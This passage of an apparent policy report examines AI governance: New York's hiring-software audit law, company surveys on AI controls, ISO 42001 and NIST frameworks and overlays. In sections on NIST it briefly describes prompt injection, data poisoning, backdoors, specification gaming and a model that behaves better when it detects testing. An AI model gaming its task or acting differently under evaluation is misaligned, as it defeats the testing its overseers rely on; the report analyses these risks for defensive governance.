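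The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised better complaint handling, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had more money and staff. That warning covered the department's work in general, so it is weak evidence about enforcement on hiring software. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also predicted stricter enforcement of this law, but DCI performs the audits the law requires and would gain from it.

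Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has since January 2026 prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to give notice when they use it. An Illinois employer therefore cannot satisfy the law just by publishing a number, though someone still has to prove the discrimination.

### Was a simple measure better than none?

Critics see Local Law 144 as close to symbolic compliance. The audit covers race and sex but not age or disability, and an employer that dislikes the result may never have to show it to anyone. Reid Skibell, a lawyer quoted by Law360, said employers can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law doesn't apply to them. The audits can also give false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants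 in each group. One auditor said programs had "passed" its standards when most applicants' race or sex was unknown.

Defenders of the law see it as a first attempt that others can improve. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed compared it to the first pancake, which usually comes out badly but makes the next ones better. Employers and their lawyers already knew the impact ratio, and anyone with the right records can calculate it. The law also gave auditors paying clients. Some auditors used the required audit to interest companies in broader reviews of their AI, and one said that clients had begun to document their systems and discuss them with staff. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to automate the audits, and their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), presents the law's shortcomings as lessons for other cities.

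The city described its calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines but did not explain why it chose them over other measures. Familiarity is a likely reason, but besides the ratio, the same 1978 guidelines describe how to check whether a hiring test predicts job performance, which would expose a program that picks at random. This check needs records of how people perform after they are hired, so it is slower and harder to require of every employer.

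I think the defense justifies the choice of formula fairly well but the rest of the law poorly. The city could have covered every program that scores applicants, and collected all the audits in one public register, without a better measure of bias. Wright and colleagues recommended both changes. Whether to require a passing score is harder to decide. It would put pressure on employers to replace biased software, but it would also punish small employers for chance results and give all employers a stronger reason to claim an exemption. The requirement would make more sense after the city had ended that exemption.

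Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Researchers cannot follow the ratios over time because most employers post nothing and some replace last year's audit with this year's. The broader reviews that auditors sold are some sign that the audits supported other controls, but no study has measured whether the audits displaced any. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for its New York jobs, and the law does not require an audit of the people who now read those applications.

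## Company surveys of 2025 and 2026: which AI controls came first

New York's law covers only hiring and promotion. For most other uses of AI, companies choose their own controls, and surveys are the main evidence of what they chose. Managers who answered the surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly described protecting AI with tools, departments and rules their companies already had. The surveys provide less evidence of why companies did this, and very little of whether it caused any harm.

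Most of the sponsors sell something that the results make look necessary. The exception is the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes official statistics in its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The consulting firm McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, ran a survey with a Stanford University institute that is reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Pentera (2026) sells security testing. Google paid for the survey behind Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) and helped write the questions.

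The accounting firm EY (2026), which also sells advice on risk, published a survey of large American companies in September. Neely's *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (2026) summarizes its figures. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers a larger EY survey, released in December.

| Sponsor | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
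| DSIT | August to December 2025 | 2,112 UK businesses | Do businesses using, adopting or considering AI have security practices for its risks? | Yes 24%, planned within a year 38%, no plans 31% |
| McKinsey and Stanford HAI | December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organizations, none in China | Is unintended action by AI a relevant risk, and are you mitigating it? | Relevant 44%, mitigating 29% |
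| Pentera | December 2025 | 300 US companies with at least 3,000 employees | What technical controls protect your AI? | Existing tools 75%, AI-specific tools 11%, evaluating AI-specific tools 64% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, paid by Google | Summer 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals | What is your top security concern about AI? | Data exposure 52%, model integrity 12% |
| EY | Published September 2026 | 202 AI decision-makers at large US public companies | Do you have an AI policy, and can you detect unauthorized agents? | Have a policy 98%, cannot detect them 26% |
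| EY and Oxford Economics, from EconoTimes | Published December 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | Could you halt an agent or revoke its access immediately? | Yes 65% |

### Old and new controls in British businesses

DSIT asked about AI for the first time in this survey, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. About 31 percent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24 percent of that group had security practices for its risks. The 24 percent figure somewhat understates how prepared businesses were, because those only considering AI had nothing to protect yet. Among all businesses, 21 percent had adopted an AI tool and about 7 percent had AI security practices, so at most about 35 percent of adopters had such practices.

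Older controls were far more common. Of all businesses, 81 percent had up-to-date malware protection, 74 percent had a policy requiring strong passwords and 73 percent restricted administrator rights. Businesses have had decades to adopt these controls, so the gap does not show that they preferred older controls to new ones. Familiarity also didn't guarantee adoption. Only 47 percent required a second login step for any of their systems, and 34 percent had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Woods and Seymour's review found that fast updates were among the controls most strongly linked to fewer incidents.

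In interviews, some organizations said they reduced the risk by limiting what AI could do. One small business ran only a tightly restricted chatbot on its website, and a charity told staff to use an AI tool that kept its data in-house. A large travel company wanted the government to set a standard for AI. A survey question about security practices may miss these limits, even though a business that keeps AI away from its accounts has probably reduced the risk more than one that has written a policy about it.

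### Which AI risks companies acted on

McKinsey asked which AI risks organizations considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. The table gives six of the 15 risks, as Stanford HAI reports them.

| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
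| Unintended or autonomous actions | 44% | 29% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% |

The survey figures partly fit the idea that companies favor controls they already know. Companies already had departments and tools for cybersecurity, compliance and privacy, and for each of these risks, the share of companies mitigating it was more than 80 percent of the share that considered it relevant. The ratio was about 66 percent for unintended actions and 64 percent for explainability.

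But companies did most about inaccuracy, and a firewall can't stop a chatbot from inventing facts. The share mitigating inaccuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent in a year. Employees who use AI often run into its mistakes, but few have seen an agent do serious damage on its own. Levitt and March's account of learning from frequent experience may therefore explain these answers better than a preference for old controls does. Some companies may also have called unintended actions relevant before they had any agents to control.

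The choice of department to govern AI fits the theory better. Information security was the most common choice, at 21 percent of organizations, unchanged from a year earlier. Risk and compliance departments rose from 13 to 19 percent and AI-specific roles from 14 to 17 percent, so companies were still giving AI to existing departments at least as fast as they were creating new roles for it. McKinsey found that organizations with AI-specific roles, or with internal audit or ethics teams, in charge averaged 2.6 on its four-point maturity scale, while those with nobody clearly responsible averaged 1.8. However, the scale includes governance, so appointing someone may raise the score before that person has changed anything.

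The rule that companies most often cited as shaping their practices was also an older one, the EU's general privacy law (GDPR), at 60 percent. Forty-three percent cited the EU AI Act, 36 percent cited ISO 42001, a management-system standard for AI, and 33 percent cited the US government's voluntary AI risk framework. The GDPR probably leads more because of legal duty than habit, since any company that handles Europeans' personal data has to follow it whether or not it uses AI.

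### Existing tools and new tests

Pentera's survey contains the most direct evidence that large companies extend familiar controls to AI. Three-quarters of the security executives said their companies protected AI with existing tools for devices, cloud services, applications or the connections between programs. Only 11 percent had tools designed for AI. Similarly, 78 percent paid for AI security out of a broader security budget, and 1 percent had a separate budget for it.

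Pentera asked what companies were using at the time, though, not what they had adopted first. Respondents could choose several answers, so the totals do not show whether the companies with AI-specific tools had started with existing ones. One of the four options was having no technical controls for AI, and the remaining figure in Pentera's chart, 33 percent, seems by elimination to be for that option. If so, at least 8 percent of respondents said both that they used existing tools and that they had no controls, and some of them probably misread the question.

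Companies had been quicker to adopt new tests than new tools. About half (52 percent) included their AI systems in penetration tests, in which specialists attack a company's own systems to find weaknesses. About two-thirds tested for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email from a supplier. The familiar control seems to have helped companies adopt a needed one, because those that already paid for penetration tests could ask the testers to add a new kind of attack, which is much easier than building a testing program from nothing. But Pentera has an interest in making such tests look normal, and its figures are hard to reconcile, since more companies reported testing for prompt injection than reported testing their AI systems.

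The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, was harsher, concluding from its own survey that many organizations were treating AI security as an extension of their privacy work and overlooking threats specific to AI. Data exposure was the top concern for 52 percent of respondents, while 12 percent chose model integrity and 10 percent chose data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in a model's training data.

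Reporting a concern is not the same as adopting a control, however, and data exposure was a sensible concern for many of these organizations. Seventy percent used OpenAI's GPT models and 48 percent used Google's Gemini. A company that uses another company's model can do little to prevent tampering with the training data, but it can stop its employees from pasting customer records into a chatbot.

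### The view that AI needs few new controls

The research and advisory firm Gartner said in 2025 that most AI security risks do not require a new set of controls. There is a good case for this, since AI systems run on ordinary servers, read ordinary databases and act through accounts with passwords and permissions. An attacker who steals an administrator's login can misuse an AI system without knowing anything about AI.

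The pattern of break-ins also supports Gartner's view. Among the breached companies in Pentera's survey, 60 percent said the attack affected laptops and other devices, 53 percent said logins and access controls, and only 18 percent said AI systems. Most of the companies used AI only in some teams, so attackers had fewer AI systems to reach, and the 18 percent figure may rise. For now, a company that buys an AI security product but leaves its administrator accounts poorly protected is probably spending its money badly.

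The weak point in Gartner's position is that "most" refers to the number of risks, and a minority of risks can cause most of the harm. For example, if existing controls can handle 80 of every 100 incidents, but each of the other 20 costs ten times as much, those 20 would account for about 71 percent of the losses.

Gartner's view also concerns security, but some of the hardest problems with AI agents involve no attacker, such as when an agent mistakenly makes a payment it had permission to make.

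### Policies, detection and shutdown

By late 2026, 41 percent of leaders surveyed by EY and Oxford Economics said their AI agents could make or approve material business decisions, and 21 percent said agents could initiate financial transactions. Only 6 percent had monitoring, detection and recovery measures that covered most or all of their agents.

In EY's September survey, 98 percent of large American companies had a formal AI policy, but 26 percent admitted that they could not detect unauthorized agents in their own systems. About half of the companies using agents had not adapted their governance to them. A policy is cheap, familiar and easy to show an auditor, so having one without being able to detect agents looks like symbolic compliance. More than 26 percent of companies probably have poor detection, because a manager who has never found an unauthorized agent cannot easily tell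 whether there are none or the company's tools have missed them.

Formal reviews seem to have done more than policies. According to Neely, 92 percent of the organizations that reviewed AI deployments this way found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. The ceremonial evaluations that Meyer and Rowan described would rarely find problems or change decisions. However, EY sells reviews of this kind, and companies may have sent their riskiest systems for review. Reviews also can't help with systems that skip them. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47 percent of decision-makers in the same survey knew their organization had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster.

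The ability to stop an agent is a familiar control, but it helps only when combined with a newer one, the ability to detect out-of-scope actions. Sixty-five percent of the leaders in EY's December survey said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. Yet in a survey by Cequence, a security vendor, only 32 percent said they could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes. Nearly 55 percent needed hours and manual steps, and 8 percent would find the problem at a scheduled review, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*.

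The samples differ, but both results could be accurate. Closing an agent's account takes seconds and works the same way as for a fired employee. Finding out that the account needs closing takes longer. An agent that schedules a wrong payment every two minutes would schedule 90 in three hours, and the off switch would not help until somebody noticed.

### Cost, knowledge and haste

Companies might rely on existing controls because they know them well, because new ones cost too much, or because good new ones do not exist yet. Survey respondents named obstacles, but the results conflict on the importance of cost. In Pentera's survey, 50 percent of executives named a lack of internal expertise and only 17 percent named a limited budget. In McKinsey's, 59 percent named gaps in knowledge and training, and 48 percent named limited resources or budget.

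Much of the disagreement about budgets could come from how the question was asked. Pentera let respondents choose only their two biggest barriers, so a company that ranked money third would not have counted toward the 17 percent. Pentera also surveyed only large companies, which spent an average of about $2.5 million a year on security, excluding salaries. Cost may matter more to smaller companies. In both surveys, though, lack of knowledge ranked above lack of money as a barrier.

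EY (2025) tried to measure this lack of knowledge by asking senior executives to identify the right controls for five AI-related risks. An average of 12 percent answered correctly, and chief risk officers scored 11 percent. The result fits an explanation based on familiarity, since managers who do not know which control a risk calls for will fall back on those they know. But EY decided which answers were correct, and specialists often disagree about that. Guessing among four options would have scored 25 percent, so the questions must have been harder than ordinary multiple choice. To test that explanation, EY would also have needed to check whether executives who scored well ran companies with different controls.

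Some survey answers suggest that products and methods for securing AI are immature. Thirty-six percent of the executives Pentera surveyed named a lack of dedicated AI security tools as a top barrier, and 30 percent said methods for testing AI were still unclear. In McKinsey's survey, 36 percent said gaps in tools and controls were holding back their use of agents. These answers support the defense that a familiar control is sometimes the only one ready to use. That defense does not fully excuse companies, because 11 percent of those in Pentera's survey had already found AI-specific tools they were willing to use.

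Haste is another possible explanation. In a poll of technology companies by EY (2026), 85 percent of leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI, and 52 percent of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. Few managers would choose "exhaustive" vetting over a timely launch, so the wording probably inflated the first figure. The second is more informative, because a project without oversight may lack new controls and some of the familiar ones too. Companies in a hurry also have reason to use existing tools, which are quicker to extend.

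None of these surveys can properly separate the explanations. To do that, researchers would have to ask when each company adopted each control, then compare companies that faced similar AI risks but already owned different tools. If companies with large log-monitoring systems adopted logging first, while those with strong software-testing teams adopted testing first, existing tools and skills would be the likely cause. If both groups made the same choices, the maturity of the available controls would be a better explanation.

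### What insurers ask for

Insurers give companies a reason to adopt controls they can prove they have. In Pentera's survey, 48 percent of companies had added at least one security product of any kind because their insurer required it. Forty-four percent said their insurer required proof of a penetration test of their AI systems.

The demand for proof can therefore encourage the use of new controls as well as old ones. The test might still be poor, as the card industry's scans often were. Pentera also relied on security executives' accounts of their insurers, and it sells the kind of test the insurers reportedly wanted.

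Some British organizations described insurers as rewarding an older set of controls. The government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates. One charity told DSIT's researchers that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without it. Another had never found the certificate very useful but was considering the stricter version because insurers were increasingly asking for it.

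These controls protect AI systems too, but an organization could earn the certificate without testing how an agent behaves. One large manufacturer could not qualify because its existing machines ran on old software. Only 5 percent of British businesses said they held the certificate, although the share among large ones rose from 21 to 35 percent in a year.

### Do companies move on to AI-specific controls?

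Many companies intended to add controls designed for AI. In Pentera's survey, 64 percent were evaluating AI-specific tools, and 21 percent expected to create a separate AI security budget within a year. Pentera compares this with the early years of cloud computing, when companies adapted their existing tools until better ones matured. The comparison is plausible, but evaluating a product does not commit a company to using it, and Pentera does not report how long the cloud transition took or how many companies completed it.

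DSIT's figures will eventually allow a better test. If every business that planned to introduce AI security practices did so within the year, the share with such practices would rise from 24 to 62 percent. If half did, the share would reach 43 percent. British businesses have a mixed record with older controls. The share requiring a second login step rose from 40 to 47 percent in a year, but the share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48 to 41 percent, back to its level of two years earlier.

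Between McKinsey's two surveys, the share of organizations without any responsible AI policies fell from 24 to 11 percent, and average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 out of 4. But a policy is the easiest of these measures to introduce, and only about 30 percent of organizations scored 3 or higher for their controls on agents. McKinsey did not report following the same organizations from one year to the next, so it cannot say whether those that began with familiar controls were more or less likely to add new ones.

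Estimates of how many organizations have adapted to agents vary widely. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries and found that 21 percent had a "mature" governance model for agents. EY's two surveys found that 6 percent had measures covering most or all agents and about 51 percent had adapted their governance to agents in some way. Much of this range comes from differing definitions, so a higher figure in a later survey by a different sponsor would not be evidence of progress.

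Broad questions also tend to produce alarming answers. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, but few managers are likely to say that their controls need no improvement.

### Whether any of these controls reduced harm

Reported rates of AI problems vary widely between the surveys. Eight percent of organizations in McKinsey's survey had experienced an AI incident. In EY's September survey, 36 percent reported an incident with material negative effects, and in its December survey, 99 percent reported at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year. EY did not ask how serious the December problems were, so a trivial error that an employee corrected may count the same as a large fraudulent payment. The respondents also came from different kinds of companies.

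EY's December survey comes closest to linking controls with results. Among organizations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77 percent of those with the full set of controls said they had prevented every such action from taking effect, compared with 62 percent of the others. The controls may have helped, but only about 105 organizations had the full set, and they may have been more careful in other ways. An organization with few agents also has fewer errors to catch, so catching all of them is easier.

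Fifty-four percent of organizations with the full set of controls were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33 percent of the others. That could be a reasonable response to better protection, but it could also cancel some of the benefit. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 payments a month, 1 percent of them are wrong, and staff catch 60 percent of the errors. Four wrong payments get through. If better controls catch 80 percent of errors, and the company responds by letting agents make 3,000 payments, six get through, although each payment is safer and the company may well come out ahead.

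Counting breaches at companies with and without a control would not settle the matter either. In DSIT's survey, 69 percent of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42 percent of the smallest, although large businesses were more likely to have every control on DSIT's list. Large businesses may attract more attackers, and DSIT suggests that smaller ones may fail to notice some attacks. A comparison of AI controls would have the same problem, because a company that starts monitoring its agents will discover errors it used to miss. Researchers would need to measure harm independently of the control, for example by having outside auditors check a random sample of agents' payments at companies with and without it.

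## ISO 42001 and the NIST frameworks: extending old control systems to AI

Much like the companies in the surveys, standards bodies have approached AI by starting with what they already had. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gave its AI standard the same structure as its information security standard. NIST is adapting for AI a catalog of security controls that it first published in 2005. Both choices make it easier for organizations to begin, and they work well against intruders who try to steal or alter a model. They work less well when the model itself behaves in a way nobody intended.

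### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so certification covers an organization's policies, roles and review procedures rather than the safety of its product. Its main clauses follow the same outline as ISO 27001, the widely used security standard. Under both, an organization decides which parts of its business to include, makes managers responsible, assesses risks, trains staff, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. A company already certified to ISO 27001 can reuse its procedures for internal audits, document control and management reviews.

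Some of the content in ISO 42001 is new. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as training data, system design records and information for users. Organizations must also assess how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. Security departments have little practice at this, because ISO 27001 deals mainly with keeping information confidential, accurate and available. An organization can leave out controls it considers irrelevant, but it must justify each omission in writing.

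An auditor first reads the documents, then interviews staff and examines a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. At the imaginary company whose AI agent schedules payments, the auditor might ask who approved the agent, read its impact assessment and check that someone dealt with the problems identified there. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. As in the card industry, the company chooses and pays the auditor.

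Amazon Web Services announced ISO 42001 certification for four AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own certification in January 2025. Each certificate applies only within a stated scope, so a buyer has to check that the scope includes the product they are buying.

Even then, the buyer learns little about how a model behaves. ISO 42001 sets no minimum accuracy or maximum rate of harmful answers. The company chooses its own measures and thresholds, so two companies with the same certificate could sell models of very different reliability.

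Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) point out in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that rules such as ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act offer little guidance on how an auditor can measure a concept like fairness. Researchers have published at least 74 lists of AI risks, but almost none explain how to test for the risks they name.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues' worked example uses published test results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers gave the model text containing people's email addresses, then tried to make it reveal them. It revealed none when they simply asked, 51 percent when they included one example of a model giving an address away, and 84 percent when they included three. A company could truthfully report that its model leaked nothing, or that it leaked an average of 45 percent across the three tests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a system by its worst result, so this one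 gets an E, the lowest grade. They work for Eticas, which sells audits, and the model is old. But someone testing a newer model would still have to decide how hard to try to make it leak data, and ISO 42001 leaves that decision to the company.

### NIST's four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency wrote it over 18 months with more than 240 organizations. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

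Governing the payment agent would mean deciding who answers for its mistakes and who can switch it off. Mapping would mean writing down what it is for, which systems it can reach and who would be hurt by a wrong payment. To measure the risk, staff might send the agent forged invoices and count how many it pays. Managing would mean acting on the result, for instance by requiring a person to approve any change of bank details.

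The framework therefore allows for the test that the imaginary company left out. But because it sets no passing score, a company can complete all four functions on paper and still run an agent that pays one in ten forged invoices.

NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies that use the framework as a checklist may then pay less attention to those subjects, although employers and lenders would still have to obey discrimination law.

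### AI overlays for an older catalog

For security, NIST has reused its general guidance. Its preliminary draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) arranges AI risks under the headings of the existing Cybersecurity Framework. A more detailed project starts from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53. The catalog covers threats including hostile attacks, human error, natural disasters and foreign intelligence services.

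An overlay adapts NIST's catalog of security controls to a particular technology. Its writers select the relevant controls, adjust them and add advice. NIST plans voluntary overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

NIST openly stated its reasons for choosing familiar controls, whereas in most of the earlier cases they had to be inferred from budgets or timing. In the presentation *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, two of the agency's project leads, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), argued that many organizations already knew the SP 800-53 catalog. They also expected the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any other software. NIST (2025) promised in the event notice to show how "familiar tools and standards" could make AI security practical.

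The project has moved slowly even though it builds on familiar controls. NIST planned to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. Instead, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay for a workshop in January and planned a full draft by the end of June. After an update on October 20, 2026, the outline was still the newest draft listed on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. That update mainly changed the project's name. A September executive order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," so recent government titles use the term even for ordinary AI systems. The overlay for agents is last in the planned order, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

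According to the outline, NIST staff take a list of known attacks on AI systems, look for controls in the catalog that would counter each one, note which of these an organization should already have, and adapt the controls to the particular use. The outline works through 11 examples and names 48 more candidate controls, from penetration tests to automatic voltage regulation.

NIST kept the requirement's original wording in all 11 examples. It added only explanation to ten of them. For the other, scanning for weaknesses, it also suggested when to scan, such as after a significant change to the model. Five of the 11 belong to the standard set of controls for moderate-risk federal systems, which NIST assumes organizations using the overlay already have. The final version may go further, since NIST asked reviewers whether it should write new controls.

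### One control, line by line

Least privilege is the rule that people and programs should have only the access their work requires. The table compares the catalog's text, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, with the AI version in the January outline.

| Part of the control | Catalog, 2020 | AI outline, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Users, and processes acting for them | People, services, AI agents, models and training pipelines |
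| How much access | Only what assigned tasks require | The minimum that the AI system's assigned functions require |
| Separate accounts | Consider creating more roles and accounts | Consider separate, unshared identities for training, running and monitoring the model |
| Changes over time | Not mentioned in the requirement | Expect permissions to change over the model's life |

The original control limits the damage from a careless employee, a dishonest one or a stolen password. The AI version mainly guards against tampering with the model or its training data. For example, a thief who takes over the account that a company's website uses to request predictions cannot teach the model to make mistakes if that account cannot alter the training data. The extension is sensible, and it required little rewriting because the 2020 text already covered programs as well as people.

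Least privilege offers less protection with the payment agent, which needs permission to edit suppliers' bank details. If the agent followed a forged email's instructions to change those details, an auditor checking for least privilege would find nothing wrong.

The old catalog has a better control for this case, separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. The agent could draft the change, and an employee could approve it after phoning the supplier. A company that had analyzed the risk could find this control, but one that simply went through the entries on access might not realize it needed separation of duties.

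### Which AI risks fit

Access, logging and supply-chain controls carry over well to AI because they protect things that computer systems already had. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file that a thief can copy, so a company can restrict and monitor access to them as it would for a customer database. A downloaded model is a component from an outside supplier. The company can record where it came from and check that nobody has altered it since, although this won't reveal a flaw that the supplier put there.

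NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes the newer risks. Attackers can feed an agent misleading text, corrupt its training data, or build a hidden backdoor into the model. A model that nobody has tampered with can also do harm by pursuing the wrong goal. One form is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal terms of its task while defeating the purpose. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of invoices might approve them all.

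The overlay's method has no obvious place for that last risk, because it starts from a list of attacks. Pillitteri and Vassilev listed "misaligned objects," apparently meaning objectives, on a slide of generative AI risks, but their worked example was model poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts a model. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) distinguishes conventional security incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source.

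Existing controls, such as restrictions on network access, can still limit the harm. The January outline also covers some risks other than attacks. It warns that small configuration changes can greatly alter a model's behavior, and it calls for organizations to hold back models that miss their quality targets. However, each organization sets its own targets, as under ISO 42001.

Testing is harder to carry over because an agent may act differently each time. In a response to NIST's request, researchers at Princeton University reported that an agent given the same task under identical conditions frequently produced different outcomes. They argued that this inconsistency could make an agent dangerous even if its goals were fine.

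Repeating a test helps with randomness but not with a model that behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1 percent of tasks. If it behaves the same way during testing, the chance of seeing at least one error in 300 trials is

1 − 0.99^300,

or about 95 percent. Now suppose it recognizes nine tests in ten and makes no errors in those. Its error rate in testing falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance of catching the problem falls to about 26 percent. The records of the two test programs would look equally thorough. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know whether the model could distinguish tests from real work, and catalogs written for ordinary software had no reason to ask.

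Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among people who answered NIST's request that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. NIST has continued to work on both kinds of risk, though largely in separate documents. A November draft from NIST (2026) revises its list of attacks to focus on agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published a week earlier, covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, and includes plans to update its older guidance on responding to incidents.

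### A stress test in consumer lending

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) examines how well NIST's AI framework suits two systems that a lender might use: a conventional model that scores the risk of each loan, and a language-model assistant that helps staff assess applications.

In the study, a language model, GPT-5.5, played four roles: a top executive, a business-line executive, a middle manager and the employee in charge of the system. In each role it used the framework to respond to three problems: a poorly justified rejection, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff relying too heavily on the system. A language model then scored the 120 responses. No lender took part, so the study is a stress test of the framework's text and cannot show how real firms behave.

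| Result | Scoring model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The framework fully fitted the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| The response improved governance | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| The response plausibly reduced risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

"Improved governance" means, for example, that a warning reached someone with the authority to act on it. A response counted as reducing risk only if it also described how the action would make harm less likely or less severe.

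The scoring model had familiar things for the simulated staff to adjust, such as score cutoffs, validation results and fair-lending tests. The assistant could affect a loan without deciding anything, by changing which facts an underwriter noticed or how they explained a rejection. The simulated staff could describe the problem of overreliance on the assistant without finding a convincing way to correct it. In the 20 responses on this problem, the framework fully fitted the system 16 times, but none earned full credit for reducing risk.

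Authority also made a large difference. All 30 of the top executive's responses improved governance, compared with 18 for the business-line executive, six for the middle manager and three for the employee in charge of the system. Yet that employee would probably be among the first to notice underwriters copying the assistant's reasoning. If real lenders resemble the simulation, making a technical team responsible for AI controls will achieve little unless the team can get a decision from someone senior.

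These results call for caution. All 120 responses received full marks for understanding the role and knowing who was responsible for what, which is unlikely in a real bank. Simons and Broniatowski argue that this makes the test conservative, since even well-informed actors often failed to reduce risk. But the scoring model's perfect 60 may partly reflect how neatly the prompts described it. The scoring rules also treated risk reduction as a step beyond better governance, so it is unsurprising that risk reduction never appeared without better governance. And 60 responses from one language model are much weaker evidence than responses from 60 lenders.

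The contrast between the two systems is still plausible, and it is relevant to what regulators are doing. Banks have long had to validate their statistical models under model risk management rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, now has a framework for examiners that extends those rules to AI, including AI used in credit decisions. The framework also has separate sections on human oversight and testing. If the simulation is right, examiners will need those sections more for assistants than for scoring models.

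### Software that collects the evidence

Companies such as Vanta and Drata sell software that automates much of audit preparation. The software connects to a customer's cloud services, personnel records and code storage, and checks whether, for example, every employee uses a second login step. It saves the results for the auditor and supplies policy templates. Vendors have added ISO 42001 to the standards they support.

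Automated checks can improve the auditing of access rules and logs. An auditor who visits once a year sees a sample of accounts on one day, while software can check every account daily. That makes it harder to neglect the rules until just before the next audit, a habit that Stevens and colleagues observed in their work on security standards. Staff who used to collect screenshots could also spend that time writing tests for the payment agent.

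Controls that require judgment are harder for software to check. It can confirm that an AI impact assessment exists, when a manager approved it and that every section contains text, but it cannot easily tell whether the writer thought about forged emails or filled in a template in ten minutes. An automated dashboard may therefore show everything in order even though the organization has given hardly any attention to the least routine part of ISO 42001, the assessment of effects on people.

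The auditor is supposed to catch this. But an auditor who accepts the software's output without checking it adds little, and one who depends on the software vendor for new clients has a reason not to look too closely. Random backchecks like those in Gujarat could also help, if neither the company nor the software vendor chose who did them.

### Should organizations extend what they have?

The case for extension is strongest for organizations that already run the older controls well. Their staff know the procedures, and their assessors know how to check them. They also share a vocabulary, which helps in a field with 74 competing lists of risks. If everyone already knows what "least privilege" means, a security team can spend the meeting on what the agent should be allowed to do. NIST's overlays are late, but a company can apply the existing catalog to its AI systems in the meantime.

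Extending existing controls to AI can also help an organization find the controls it lacks, if it assesses the gaps honestly. The last step in Pillitteri and Vassilev's proposed method is a gap analysis, in which the organization identifies the AI risks its existing controls do not address. This is the easiest step to skip, because a company that has matched its AI systems to a long list of existing controls already has something impressive to show.

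Organizations with weak security gain less from an AI overlay because NIST's outline assumes that the moderate-risk controls are already in place, though the agency says it may revisit this. Fewer than half of British businesses required a second login step on any system, so many of them probably lack the controls that an overlay would add to.

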